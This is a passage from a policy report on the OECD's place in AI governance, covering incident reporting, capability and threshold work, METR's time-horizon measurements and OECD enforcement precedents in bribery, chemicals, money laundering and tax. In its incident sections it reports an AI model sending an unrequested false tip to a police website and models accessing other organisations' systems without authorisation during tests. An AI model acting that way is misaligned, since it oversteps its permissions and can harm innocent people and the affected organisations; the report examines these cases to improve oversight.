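The common reporting form could reduce this dependence on journalists. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on four existing schemes, including the monitor, the independent database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Together the schemes contain 88 different items of information, of which the framework keeps 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four schemes, and the other 19 were included because they fill gaps.

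Seven of the 29 items are compulsory for anyone who uses the form:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system relates to it, for example as a direct cause, a contributing factor or through human error
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity, from hazard to disaster
7. the type of harm

The optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A report could therefore be complete without identifying the model or its developer. This is reasonable for a member of the public who doesn't know which model is behind a chatbot, but much less so for a developer reporting on its own product. Perset and colleagues allow an authority that adopts the form to make more items compulsory.

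Almost anyone could fill in the form, including regulators, campaign groups, users, people harmed by the system, and the developer's own employees. The OECD plans to accept these reports through the monitor, but its methodology page still lists open submission as under development. The OECD also wants to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would be more reliable than news articles and would help with accountability.

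Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the form but name none that has adopted it. The form only standardises information about incidents. It doesn't create a duty to report, set a deadline or specify who must investigate. If Brazil and Japan both collected this information, their cases would be comparable. Agreeing on a standard early is worthwhile because changing two established national systems later would be expensive.

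The form is also a fair example of GPAI's speed. Staff proposed a common framework in November 2022, and GPAI's members approved the final text, a set of fields for a voluntary questionnaire, in December 2024.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. The public learned about it in October.

Under the OECD's definitions, how the event is classified depends on what happened next. If officers discarded the tip, it probably caused none of the four kinds of harm, and the event was a hazard. If they questioned someone because of it, the model had contributed to a violation of that person's rights, and the event was an incident. One could even argue that it was a serious hazard, because a false tip could plausibly lead to a wrongful arrest. Officials could reasonably disagree, and the classification matters because many reporting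 rules apply only to serious incidents.

An Anthropic employee could have filled in the seven compulsory items roughly as follows.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model sends false tip to police website |
| Description | What the model was supposed to do, what it wrote and how the company found out |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause |
| Submitter | The employee's role, email address and employer |
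| Supporting material | A copy of the tip and the log of the model's actions |
| Severity | Hazard, or incident if the tip harmed someone |
| Harm type | Public interest, and also human rights or reputation if the tip named a person |

The form has no option for an agent that does something nobody told it to do, which may be the most important category for frontier AI. The closest option is "direct cause", but the form describes it as a malfunction or an erroneous output. The most relevant other items, such as the system's level of autonomy and the steps needed to reproduce the event, are optional. Other developers would find the reproduction steps very useful.

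A monitor based on news could not have detected any of this before October, because no newspaper had reported it. Better software would not have helped. The police could have known that the tip was false, but not necessarily that a model had written it. The company could have discovered what its model had done, but only by checking.

A similar case shows how such a delay can distort counts of incidents by date. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. The monitor's first entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, when the news came out. A second entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and appears to cover the same breaches. A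 count by date would therefore show one case in July, one in September and none in April, when the breaches began.

According to the July entry, Anthropic also found the breaches through an internal review, which it started because OpenAI had had a similar incident. This is the best evidence in the monitor that reporting incidents can prevent harm, because one developer's disclosure led another to check its own systems. If Anthropic had learned of OpenAI's case earlier, it might have found its own problem sooner, perhaps before the later breaches.

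### What a confidential or compulsory report would have added

A confidential report about the false tip could have reached a government, the police and other developers before any newspaper knew. The police could have removed the tip from their files, and other developers could have searched their logs for similar actions. The report could also have included details that a company would hesitate to publish, such as the exact instructions that led the model to the website. Companies can already report attacks on AI systems confidentially through a site that the non-profit MITRE opened in April 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report, but it isn't clear that the site covers an agent that misbehaves without an attacker.

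A legal duty to report would add a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Wei and Heim cite some evidence that such duties work, a finding that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But compulsory systems usually cover only severe harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. A tip that the police ignored would almost certainly not be serious enough, so a typical compulsory rule would have missed it.

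Governments could write a broader rule, for instance that developers must report every unauthorised action by a model on someone else's computer system. The rule would need precise wording. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers facing vague requirements denied that defects were related to safety, and in one case later recalled cars for the same defects. Even under a precise rule, the reporting period would begin only when the company notices the event. Developers would have to monitor their models more closely to notice events sooner.

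### Trends, early warning or accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and rail, and identified seven choices that shape any such system. The table compares the OECD's arrangements with these seven choices.

| Choice | The OECD's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Evidence for policymakers and learning from past cases |
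| Who reports, and to whom | Journalists, in effect, to the public; later anyone, to the OECD |
| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights together |
| Stage of the risk | Everything from distant dangers to actual harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | News reports are public; people who use the form must identify themselves to the OECD |
| What happens afterwards | Publication, with no investigation or penalty |

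This system mainly provides evidence on trends, and only on trends in news coverage. Still, an official in a small country can use it to find examples of AI fraud from fifty other countries in a few minutes, for free, and to see which kinds of harm her own press has not yet covered.

The monitor is poor at early warning. It can alert one country to a scam that newspapers in another have already covered, and for deepfake fraud a few days' notice may be enough. But the most worrying events at frontier developers begin inside a company, and the monitor records them only after the press reports them.

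The monitor also does little for accountability. An entry may embarrass a company, but it repeats what the press has already published, and the OECD doesn't vouch for it. Nobody at the OECD asks the company what went wrong or checks whether it fixed the problem. Adding court rulings would improve the record, but any accountability would come from the courts.

The OECD could try to do all three jobs, but Wei and Heim found that few systems have more than one goal. People report their own mistakes more readily if they don't expect a fine, but holding them accountable requires fines or similar penalties. The industries Wei and Heim studied often run separate systems for the two purposes.

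### Could the OECD run a confidential channel?

The best model for early warning is probably the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and other staff report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish the people who filed them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

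The OECD has one of the advantages NASA has in collecting aviation safety reports. It doesn't regulate the companies and can't fine them, so a developer might tell the OECD things it wouldn't tell a regulator. The OECD also has incident definitions, a common reporting form and staff who know the subject.

A similar system for AI would face considerable obstacles. When American railways copied the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Removing names would also protect them less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that any competent reader could guess which one a report described. And the OECD can't promise that a court won't order a company to hand over its report, because only national laws can prevent that.

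The International Atomic Energy Agency's incident reporting system avoids some of these problems. Countries generally need a national system before they can join, and they pass on the cases from which others can learn. For frontier AI, a national body could receive the confidential report, with legal protection, and send the OECD a version without trade secrets. The OECD would then circulate it to other governments and developers in the common format. The US–China channel for AI incidents and the shared alerts promised in the Paris Call could also use this format to describe events.

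Such a system would depend mostly on the United States. If it collected reports of near misses from its developers and shared them, the OECD could start with a few dozen reports a year and a small staff. If it didn't, the OECD would receive very few reports, even with a good form.

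## Assessing frontier risks: what the OECD analyses and what others test

An incident record covers only what has already gone wrong. Governments also need someone to find out what a new model could do, by itself or if people misuse it, before its developer releases it. The OECD is an odd candidate for that job because its staff mostly study growth, jobs, schools and tax, but several of its recent projects deal with the most capable models.

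### Measuring models against people

In mid-2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI systems with people in nine abilities, from language to handling objects. The OECD's education research centre developed them over five years as part of a project on the future of skills. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report and another 25 reviewed it.

Each ability has a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers things that AI systems have done easily for years, and a system at level 5 can do everything a person can in that area. To reach a level, a system must show most of the abilities in that level's description "consistently and reliably". For example, a robot arm that picks up objects of various shapes in a controlled space is at level 2 for manipulation. To reach level 3, it would also have to cope with moderate clutter, changing surroundings and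 objects of different sizes and weights.

In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts rate the best systems at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. They rate the best systems at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (roughly, checking one's own thinking), manipulation and robotic intelligence. No single system has all these ratings. The creativity rating is based on systems like AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while the experts rate typical language models at level 2 in creativity.

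These ratings describe AI in November 2024, when GPT-4o was among the most advanced language models. The OECD promised to review agents released in 2025 for its next edition and to develop a regular procedure for updates, but its website still shows the old ratings. Governments therefore can't use the indicators to judge what models can do now. OECD staff have since reported that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the rating for problem solving is probably too low.

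Newer ratings would still leave out the main dangers, because none of the nine scales measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, break into a computer network or deceive its testers. The scales are much better suited to questions about work. *The OECD AI exposure measure* uses them to compare AI with the demands of different occupations, which helps labour ministries but is of little use to security agencies. It finds the closest match in routine office work and the weakest in jobs that need judgement and responsibility.

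### Four futures for AI

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures is the part of its network closest to frontier risk. Under the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), members identify possible milestones in advanced AI, consider its long-term benefits and risks, and suggest policies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was one of the group's three co-chairs in 2024, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. At a meeting in November 2024, the group discussed an international report on the safety of advanced AI, a survey on thresholds, and projects for 2025 (OECD, 2025).

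Members of the group also commented on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios:

- Progress stalls, and the best models of 2030 resemble those of 2025.
- Progress slows, and models do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues, and models do many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
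- Progress accelerates, and AI equals or surpasses people in most or all abilities.

For the first scenario, they compare AI to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. That is honest, but a minister can't do much with a range from no progress to machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Their account of what progress depends on is more useful, because officials can monitor, for instance, whether larger training runs still produce better models and whether developers are running short of electricity.

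### Thresholds for dangerous models

The OECD's most relevant work on frontier AI concerns thresholds, which are points set in advance at which a developer must take extra precautions. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm, or how much computing power the developer used to train it.

OECD staff and outside researchers asked experts how governments should use such thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 of the 379 people invited gave their views on up to 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when it exceeds one.

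Survey respondents disagreed about the role of computing power, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. They also disagreed about what a company should do after crossing a threshold, beyond disclosing it. A government writing a rule would need to settle that question. The survey probably overstates support for thresholds, since it included no direct question about whether they are a good idea, and about 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's own expert network.

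The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit continued the discussion at the AI Action Summit with people from AI companies and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American aviation rules set a limit of one per billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. Some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for frontier AI, because models change constantly and have countless uses and a short accident record. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it started discussing thresholds.

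This work on frontier risk is serious, and it is evidence against the criticism that the OECD cares only about economics. But neither the survey nor the summit discussion produced a threshold that a government could adopt.

### Which of these are OECD positions

The OECD publishes official standards, staff research and guest posts under similar logos, so readers can easily mistake one for another. The table lists them separately.

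| Work | Who wrote it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on AI | Member governments | Official standard |
| Capability indicators | OECD staff and outside experts | OECD publication, still in trial form |
| Scenarios for 2030 | OECD staff | Working paper with the authors' own views |
| Survey on thresholds | OECD staff and outside researchers | White paper reporting experts' opinions |
| Paper on agents in organisations | OECD | Working paper |
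| Summary of the summit discussion | Organisers of the session | Blog post with its authors' own views |
| Posts on evaluation and uncertainty | Outside contributors | Guest posts with their authors' own views |

Only the Recommendation commits governments to anything. Nine GPAI delegations, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, contributed to the scenarios, but the paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The acknowledgements don't mention the United States.

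For the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), staff interviewed organisations in several regions and sectors about how they build, use and govern AI agents. The interviews should help officials understand ordinary use, but they can't establish what an agent will do when someone attacks it or when it finds a way around its limits.

In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 guest post on the OECD's site, Lee Tiedrich argues that evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in real use, partly because test conditions differ from the real world. Tiedrich also thinks better evaluation would encourage companies to adopt AI and get more from their investments. Governments should not cite the post as the OECD's position. The same applies to the December 2026 post about agents escaping their tests, which Catherine Régis, Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote for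 the OECD's blog.

### Six priorities, none of them about severe risk

Ministers showed what they want from the partnership when the GPAI Council met in February 2026. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) lists six key projects:

1. Track more national policies, and collect live data on computing capacity and AI investment.
2. Make the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use, widen its scope and attract more participants.
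3. Continue analysing new developments such as AI agents.
4. Add open-source tools to a catalogue for building trustworthy AI.
5. Develop a toolkit that helps countries write AI policies.
6. Study how AI is changing agriculture and other sectors.

None of the six mentions severe risks such as weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The second and third could cover them, depending on how staff carry out the work. Governments could also use data on computing capacity to see where someone might train a frontier model, though ministers listed it together with investment data. At most, then, three of the six could help with severe risks, and none is intended mainly for that.

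A country that wanted GPAI to concentrate on frontier risk would first have to persuade the others to change this list, although the ministers described GPAI's mission as promoting AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy".

### How many people work on this

It is unclear how many people the OECD employs to work on AI or how much it spends on them. The Council's statement assigns no staff or money to any of the six projects, and the OECD's total budget is a poor guide because it also pays for work on many other subjects, such as farming and tax.

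The bylines suggest that a small group at the OECD handles several frontier topics at once, although other staff certainly help without being authors. Six people from the OECD's foresight unit and its division on AI and emerging technologies wrote the scenarios paper. Three OECD staff co-wrote the thresholds survey, and two of them, Karine Perset and Kasumi Sugimoto, also worked on the scenarios. Perset also co-wrote the OECD's papers on incidents.

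A government considering the OECD as a hub should ask how many OECD staff have tested a frontier model themselves or could find the weak point in someone else's test, rather than how many work on AI in total.

### Who tests the models

The OECD does not test frontier models or inspect the companies that build them. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do some of that work. In November 2024, ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of these institutes. Its members have run joint tests and compared methods, so governments already have a separate forum for the technical work.

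Independent evaluators have recently begun examining companies' internal work more closely. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Governments would want to know this early, since faster research could leave them less time to respond to the next model.

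The public saw only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where the redactions mattered. But outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR itself was uncertain because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

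If the OECD relied only on published evaluations, it would have the same gaps. To fill them, it would need an agreement that lets evaluators or national institutes share confidential findings with a few cleared officials. It could also copy METR's practice and state publicly when a company or government has removed evidence that affects a conclusion.

### The Safety Report and the UN panel

Scientists also assess the evidence on frontier risk mainly outside the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026) brings together research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what dangers they pose and how to make them safer. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an expert panel.

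The Safety Report doesn't test models either. It reviews and compares other people's research, much as the UN's climate panel does. Unlike the OECD's work, it focuses mainly on severe risk, and experts rather than governments decide what it says. A GPAI report needs every member's approval. The Safety Report is therefore the better source for a clear judgement on how dangerous a new capability is.

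The two bodies already work together. Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the OECD directorate that handles AI, is one of the Safety Report's 92 listed authors, and the report's writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues. The OECD states in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the scenarios also contributed to the 2026 Safety Report.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI of 40 independent experts to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The panel has a stronger claim than the OECD to represent the whole world, but it lacks the OECD's permanent staff of policy analysts.

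A third general review of the science from the OECD would add little. The Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, however, so somebody still has to work out what its findings mean for a regulator in Chile or Slovenia, and OECD staff could do that well.

### How far models move between meetings

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks mostly involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

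Six months contain 1.67 such doublings, or roughly a threefold rise, and twelve months contain 3.33, or a tenfold rise. Hobbs and colleagues used an older estimate of one doubling every seven months, so the table shows both rates.

| OECD interval | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the scenarios' latest evidence to their publication | 4 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
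| From one Plenary to the next | 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| From one company report to the next | 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose a Plenary in late November 2026 started work on a rule for today's models, which can do 27 hours of software development, or little more than three working days. If the faster trend continued, the best public models would reach about 86 hours, or two working weeks, by the next Plenary, and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

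The scenarios are going out of date just as fast. At the current pace, the best models would be able to do tasks that take a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, around September 2027. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, models do month-long tasks in 2030. The comparison is rough because that scenario covers many kinds of professional work, while METR mostly measures software tasks. But on this measure, the scenario where progress stops soon after 2025 is already wrong. Even at the slower rate, the time horizon would have grown about twelvefold since the experts rated AI's capabilities in November 2024.

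### What the time horizon leaves out

A tenfold longer time horizon on METR's measure doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. The measure doesn't show whether a model can help build a biological weapon, whether its safeguards work or whether it will follow instructions. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for a company to use for important work without supervision.

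Models are weaker at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A government therefore shouldn't assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can plan a research programme, even if it can write most of the code.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

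The growth rate seems more reliable than the exact number of hours. In a discussion forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks, which the analysis did not test.

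The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

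If Naam is right, models may change ordinary office work more gradually than the table implies, which would give labour ministries more time. But a government would be unwise to plan on the slower figure for severe risks such as hacking, which is closer to the software tasks that METR measures than to most office work. An attacker can also often try again after a failure.

### Can a hub rely on other people's tests?

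The best defence of the OECD is that a hub may not need to do its own testing. Governments rely on the UN climate panel's assessments even though the panel doesn't run its own weather stations. The OECD could collect findings from national institutes, METR and the Safety Report, explain them to non-specialist officials, and work out what rules would follow from them.

The OECD's economic expertise would be valuable if governments were considering a rule that every frontier model needs an outside test before release. Finance ministries would ask what the rule would cost, whether only the largest companies could afford it, and whether developers would move abroad. Testers can't answer those questions, and a rule that ignores them may never get through a parliament. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries and found no widespread job losses from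 AI so far, though early-career workers seem to be at greater risk. Testers such as METR have no comparable way to collect evidence from so many countries.

OECD staff can also handle conflicting studies. Hobbs and colleagues cited one trial of AI coding tools in which developers completed tasks 26% faster and another in which experienced developers became about 20% slower, and they said researchers were still investigating the reasons. Officials who read only one of those trials could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

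Economic expertise may help even where nobody can estimate the danger. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé recommend a guide for policymakers that focuses less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities and keeping harm from spreading. For AI-assisted hacking, that could mean backup systems for hospitals and banks. Governments already make such plans for other shocks, and they can do so without knowing the exact odds of an attack.

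The comparison with the climate panel is imperfect because climate scientists publish most of their data, while much of the important evidence on frontier models stays inside a few companies. The OECD can rely on outside testers only if they have access to the models and are allowed to share what they find. In its work at Anthropic, METR had access but was only partly free to share its findings.

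The OECD would also need enough technical staff to judge the findings. If a developer and an outside tester disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, officials without technical expertise could only report both views. The OECD could borrow a few experienced testers from national institutes for a year or two, which would be much cheaper than building its own laboratory.

Timing would still limit what the OECD could do. Its help would probably be good enough for a rule that governments expect to keep for five years, since a few months' delay would matter less. But if an evaluator found a serious problem two weeks before a release, governments would have to call the developer and their own testing institutes directly, because the next Plenary could be months away.

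## Turning recommendations into obligations: how OECD rules gain force

None of the OECD's AI instruments are binding, but governments working through the OECD or from its offices have accepted duties with real force in other fields. They used a different method in each of four fields: bribery, chemical testing, money laundering and company tax.

### Bribery: governments examine one another

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Competitors elsewhere could still pay bribes, and in some countries could deduct them from their taxes, so the U.S. government pressed other OECD members to adopt the same rule. The members agreed on a recommendation in 1994 and turned it into a treaty, the Anti-Bribery Convention, which they signed in December 1997, two decades after the American law.

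The Convention legally obliges its 46 parties to make foreign bribery a crime (OECD, 2026). Eight of them are not OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. Together with Ukraine, which is in the process of joining, the parties account for more than two-thirds of world exports, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). China is not a party, and in 2024 the OECD listed it with India and Indonesia as the only G20 countries that took no part.

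Every party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention has to undergo peer review. Experts from other countries examine its laws, meet people outside government and check whether prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes. The country under review cannot veto the report, and the OECD publishes every one. In GPAI, by contrast, any member can block a report. The bribery reviews show that governments can agree to give up their veto for a particular purpose, even in an organisation that runs on consensus.

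A country that fails its review gets a bad report but no fine. *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do* (Boguslawski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the reviewers praised progress in Latvia and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia. Such reports can lead to reform. The reviewers criticized Britain's outdated bribery laws in 2008, and Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010, though a scandal over arms sales had also embarrassed the government. Results vary a good deal between countries, and the OECD itself calls enforcement "steady, but uneven".

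The OECD's anti-bribery system also depended on one country more than its rules suggest. In *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, Bonucci, a former OECD director for legal affairs, and Maia Daniel (2026) argue that the system rested for 25 years on an unstated assumption that one party would set the pace, and that this no longer holds. They almost certainly mean the United States, whose president paused enforcement of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in February 2025.

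### Chemicals: one test counts everywhere

Around 1,000 new chemicals reach the market each year, and most governments want safety data before they allow one. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, if a laboratory in one participating country follows the OECD's test methods and rules on good laboratory practice, the other participating countries must accept the data. Without this agreement, a company might have to repeat the same animal test for each country.

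Governments don't have to reach the same conclusion. Japan and Canada can read the same toxicity study and set different limits for the chemical. This probably made the system easier to accept, since no government had to give up its own judgement about risk.

OECD members built the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in stages. A binding Council decision in 1981 required them to accept one another's data, and a second act in 1989 set out how governments should recognise one another's checks on laboratories, according to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. The OECD now lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand as full participants.

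A country joining the system starts with provisional status. The OECD then evaluates the national programme that inspects its laboratories, and the country becomes a full participant only if the programme passes. Other countries can refuse data from a laboratory that breaks the rules, so its client may have to pay for the test again. The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year. Companies and governments both have a reason to keep it going.

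### Money laundering: a list that banks read

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but the Task Force is a separate body with its own members, including China and India. Regional partner bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories.

Those standards are formally just recommendations. They have force because examiners check each country's laws and how well they work, and because the Task Force publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. A country on its "grey list" has to follow an agreed plan under closer monitoring. The Task Force tells other governments to take extra precautions, and sometimes countermeasures, when dealing with the few countries on its "black list". Foreign banks react to both lists by asking for more documents, delaying payments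 or dropping customers. Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all tightened their rules to get off the grey list.

The Task Force issued its first blacklist in 2000, 11 years after it was founded. Blacklisting required no treaty, but it relies on private firms abroad to create difficulties for a listed country.

### Tax: how the minimum rate works

The tax agreement is the most ambitious of the four, and the most worrying for anyone who hopes to copy it. The OECD began its project against tax avoidance by multinationals in 2013. It later opened the talks to non-members through the Inclusive Framework, which includes China and now has 147 members. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) recounts how more than 135 of them agreed on a two-part deal in 2021. One part would give countries a share of the taxable profits of companies that have customers there. The other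 set a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with revenue above €750 million.

The minimum tax has an ingenious way of dealing with countries that refuse to apply it. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country where it pays only 10% in tax. Leaving aside various deductions, it is €5 million short of the minimum. The original rules gave several governments a chance to collect the difference, in this order:

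1. The country where the group earned the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can charge the parent.
3. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 countries adopted agreement on global minimum tax* describes this rule as a backstop for the one before it.

A government gained little by staying out, because another government could tax the same profit. The EU adopted its directive in late 2022 and Britain passed its law in 2023, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

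### How the United States won an exemption

Congress never adopted the global corporate tax deal. The United States had its own minimum tax of roughly 10% (Bangkok Post, *Trump effectively pulls US out of global corporate tax deal*), so other countries could have charged American companies a top-up tax.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress approved it. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), also gave the Treasury 60 days to propose responses to foreign taxes that hit American companies disproportionately. The declaration changed little in American law. The threat of retaliation mattered far more, and it became concrete when Congress considered section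 899, a new tax provision aimed at investors and companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair.

In June, the other G7 governments gave way and accepted in a joint statement (G7, 2025) that groups with an American parent would be fully exempt from the second and third rules, for their profits at home and abroad. The ministers called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding. In effect, they traded the exemption for the withdrawal of the threat, though they also pointed to the minimum taxes that American companies already pay at home.

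The Inclusive Framework still had to agree, and on 5 January 2026 its 147 members adopted a "side-by-side" package. It simplified paperwork, treated some tax incentives more generously, provided for a later review of whether competition remains fair, and exempted groups based in countries with suitable minimum taxes of their own. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) describes the exemption in general terms, but only the United States qualified on the day of the agreement, according to the accounting network RSM.

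Domestic top-up taxes survived, so in the example above, the country where an American group earned its €100 million can still collect the missing €5 million. If it chooses not to, no other country can use the OECD's rules to collect the money. Domestic top-up taxes can still raise substantial revenue. Ireland, where many large American companies book profits, expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

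Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, criticise the result as fragmented and flawed but still prefer it to abandoning the tax. That seems right, because the 146 members could not make the United States follow the common rule but kept the right to tax profits earned on their own territory. The part of the deal on sharing profits with customers' countries is still stalled, and in autumn 2026 the Framework's members asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

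Even before the American reversal, many developing countries thought the OECD talks had neglected their interests. African governments, led by Nigeria, began pushing for a UN tax treaty in 2022. Only eight countries, all of them rich, voted against the mandate for the negotiations. Bajpai reports that negotiators are due to submit a text in September 2027. The developing countries had been invited to join the OECD's talks but evidently did not think they had an equal say.

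| Case | Who takes part beyond OECD members | What reviewers check | What failure costs | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Bribery Convention | Eight countries, not China | Laws and prosecutions | A critical public report | 20 years from the American law to the treaty |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Seven countries, not China | Laboratories and their inspectors | Other countries can refuse the data | 16 years from the first decision to opening the system to non-members |
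| Financial Action Task Force | China, India and others; more than 200 countries and territories through partner bodies | Laws and how well they work | A place on a public list, and trouble with foreign banks | 11 years to the first blacklist |
| Inclusive Framework on tax | More than 100 countries and territories, including China | Whether national tax rules match the common model | Other countries collect the tax, except from American groups | Eight years to the deal, and longer to national laws |

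### A definition that became law

Lawmakers have so far given the OECD's work on AI legal force in a simpler way, by copying its wording. An American law of January 2021 that set up a national AI programme defines AI almost exactly as the OECD did in 2019, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the OECD's revised wording, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, including content, for explicit or implicit objectives. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses very similar language.

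None of this required a treaty or a vote of all the OECD's members. The timing also helped, since the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act. Lawmakers who need a definition quickly will often take one that dozens of governments have already accepted. But a copied definition doesn't automatically change when the OECD revises the original. The 2021 American law kept the old definition, so the United States and the EU now have different versions of the same standard in force.

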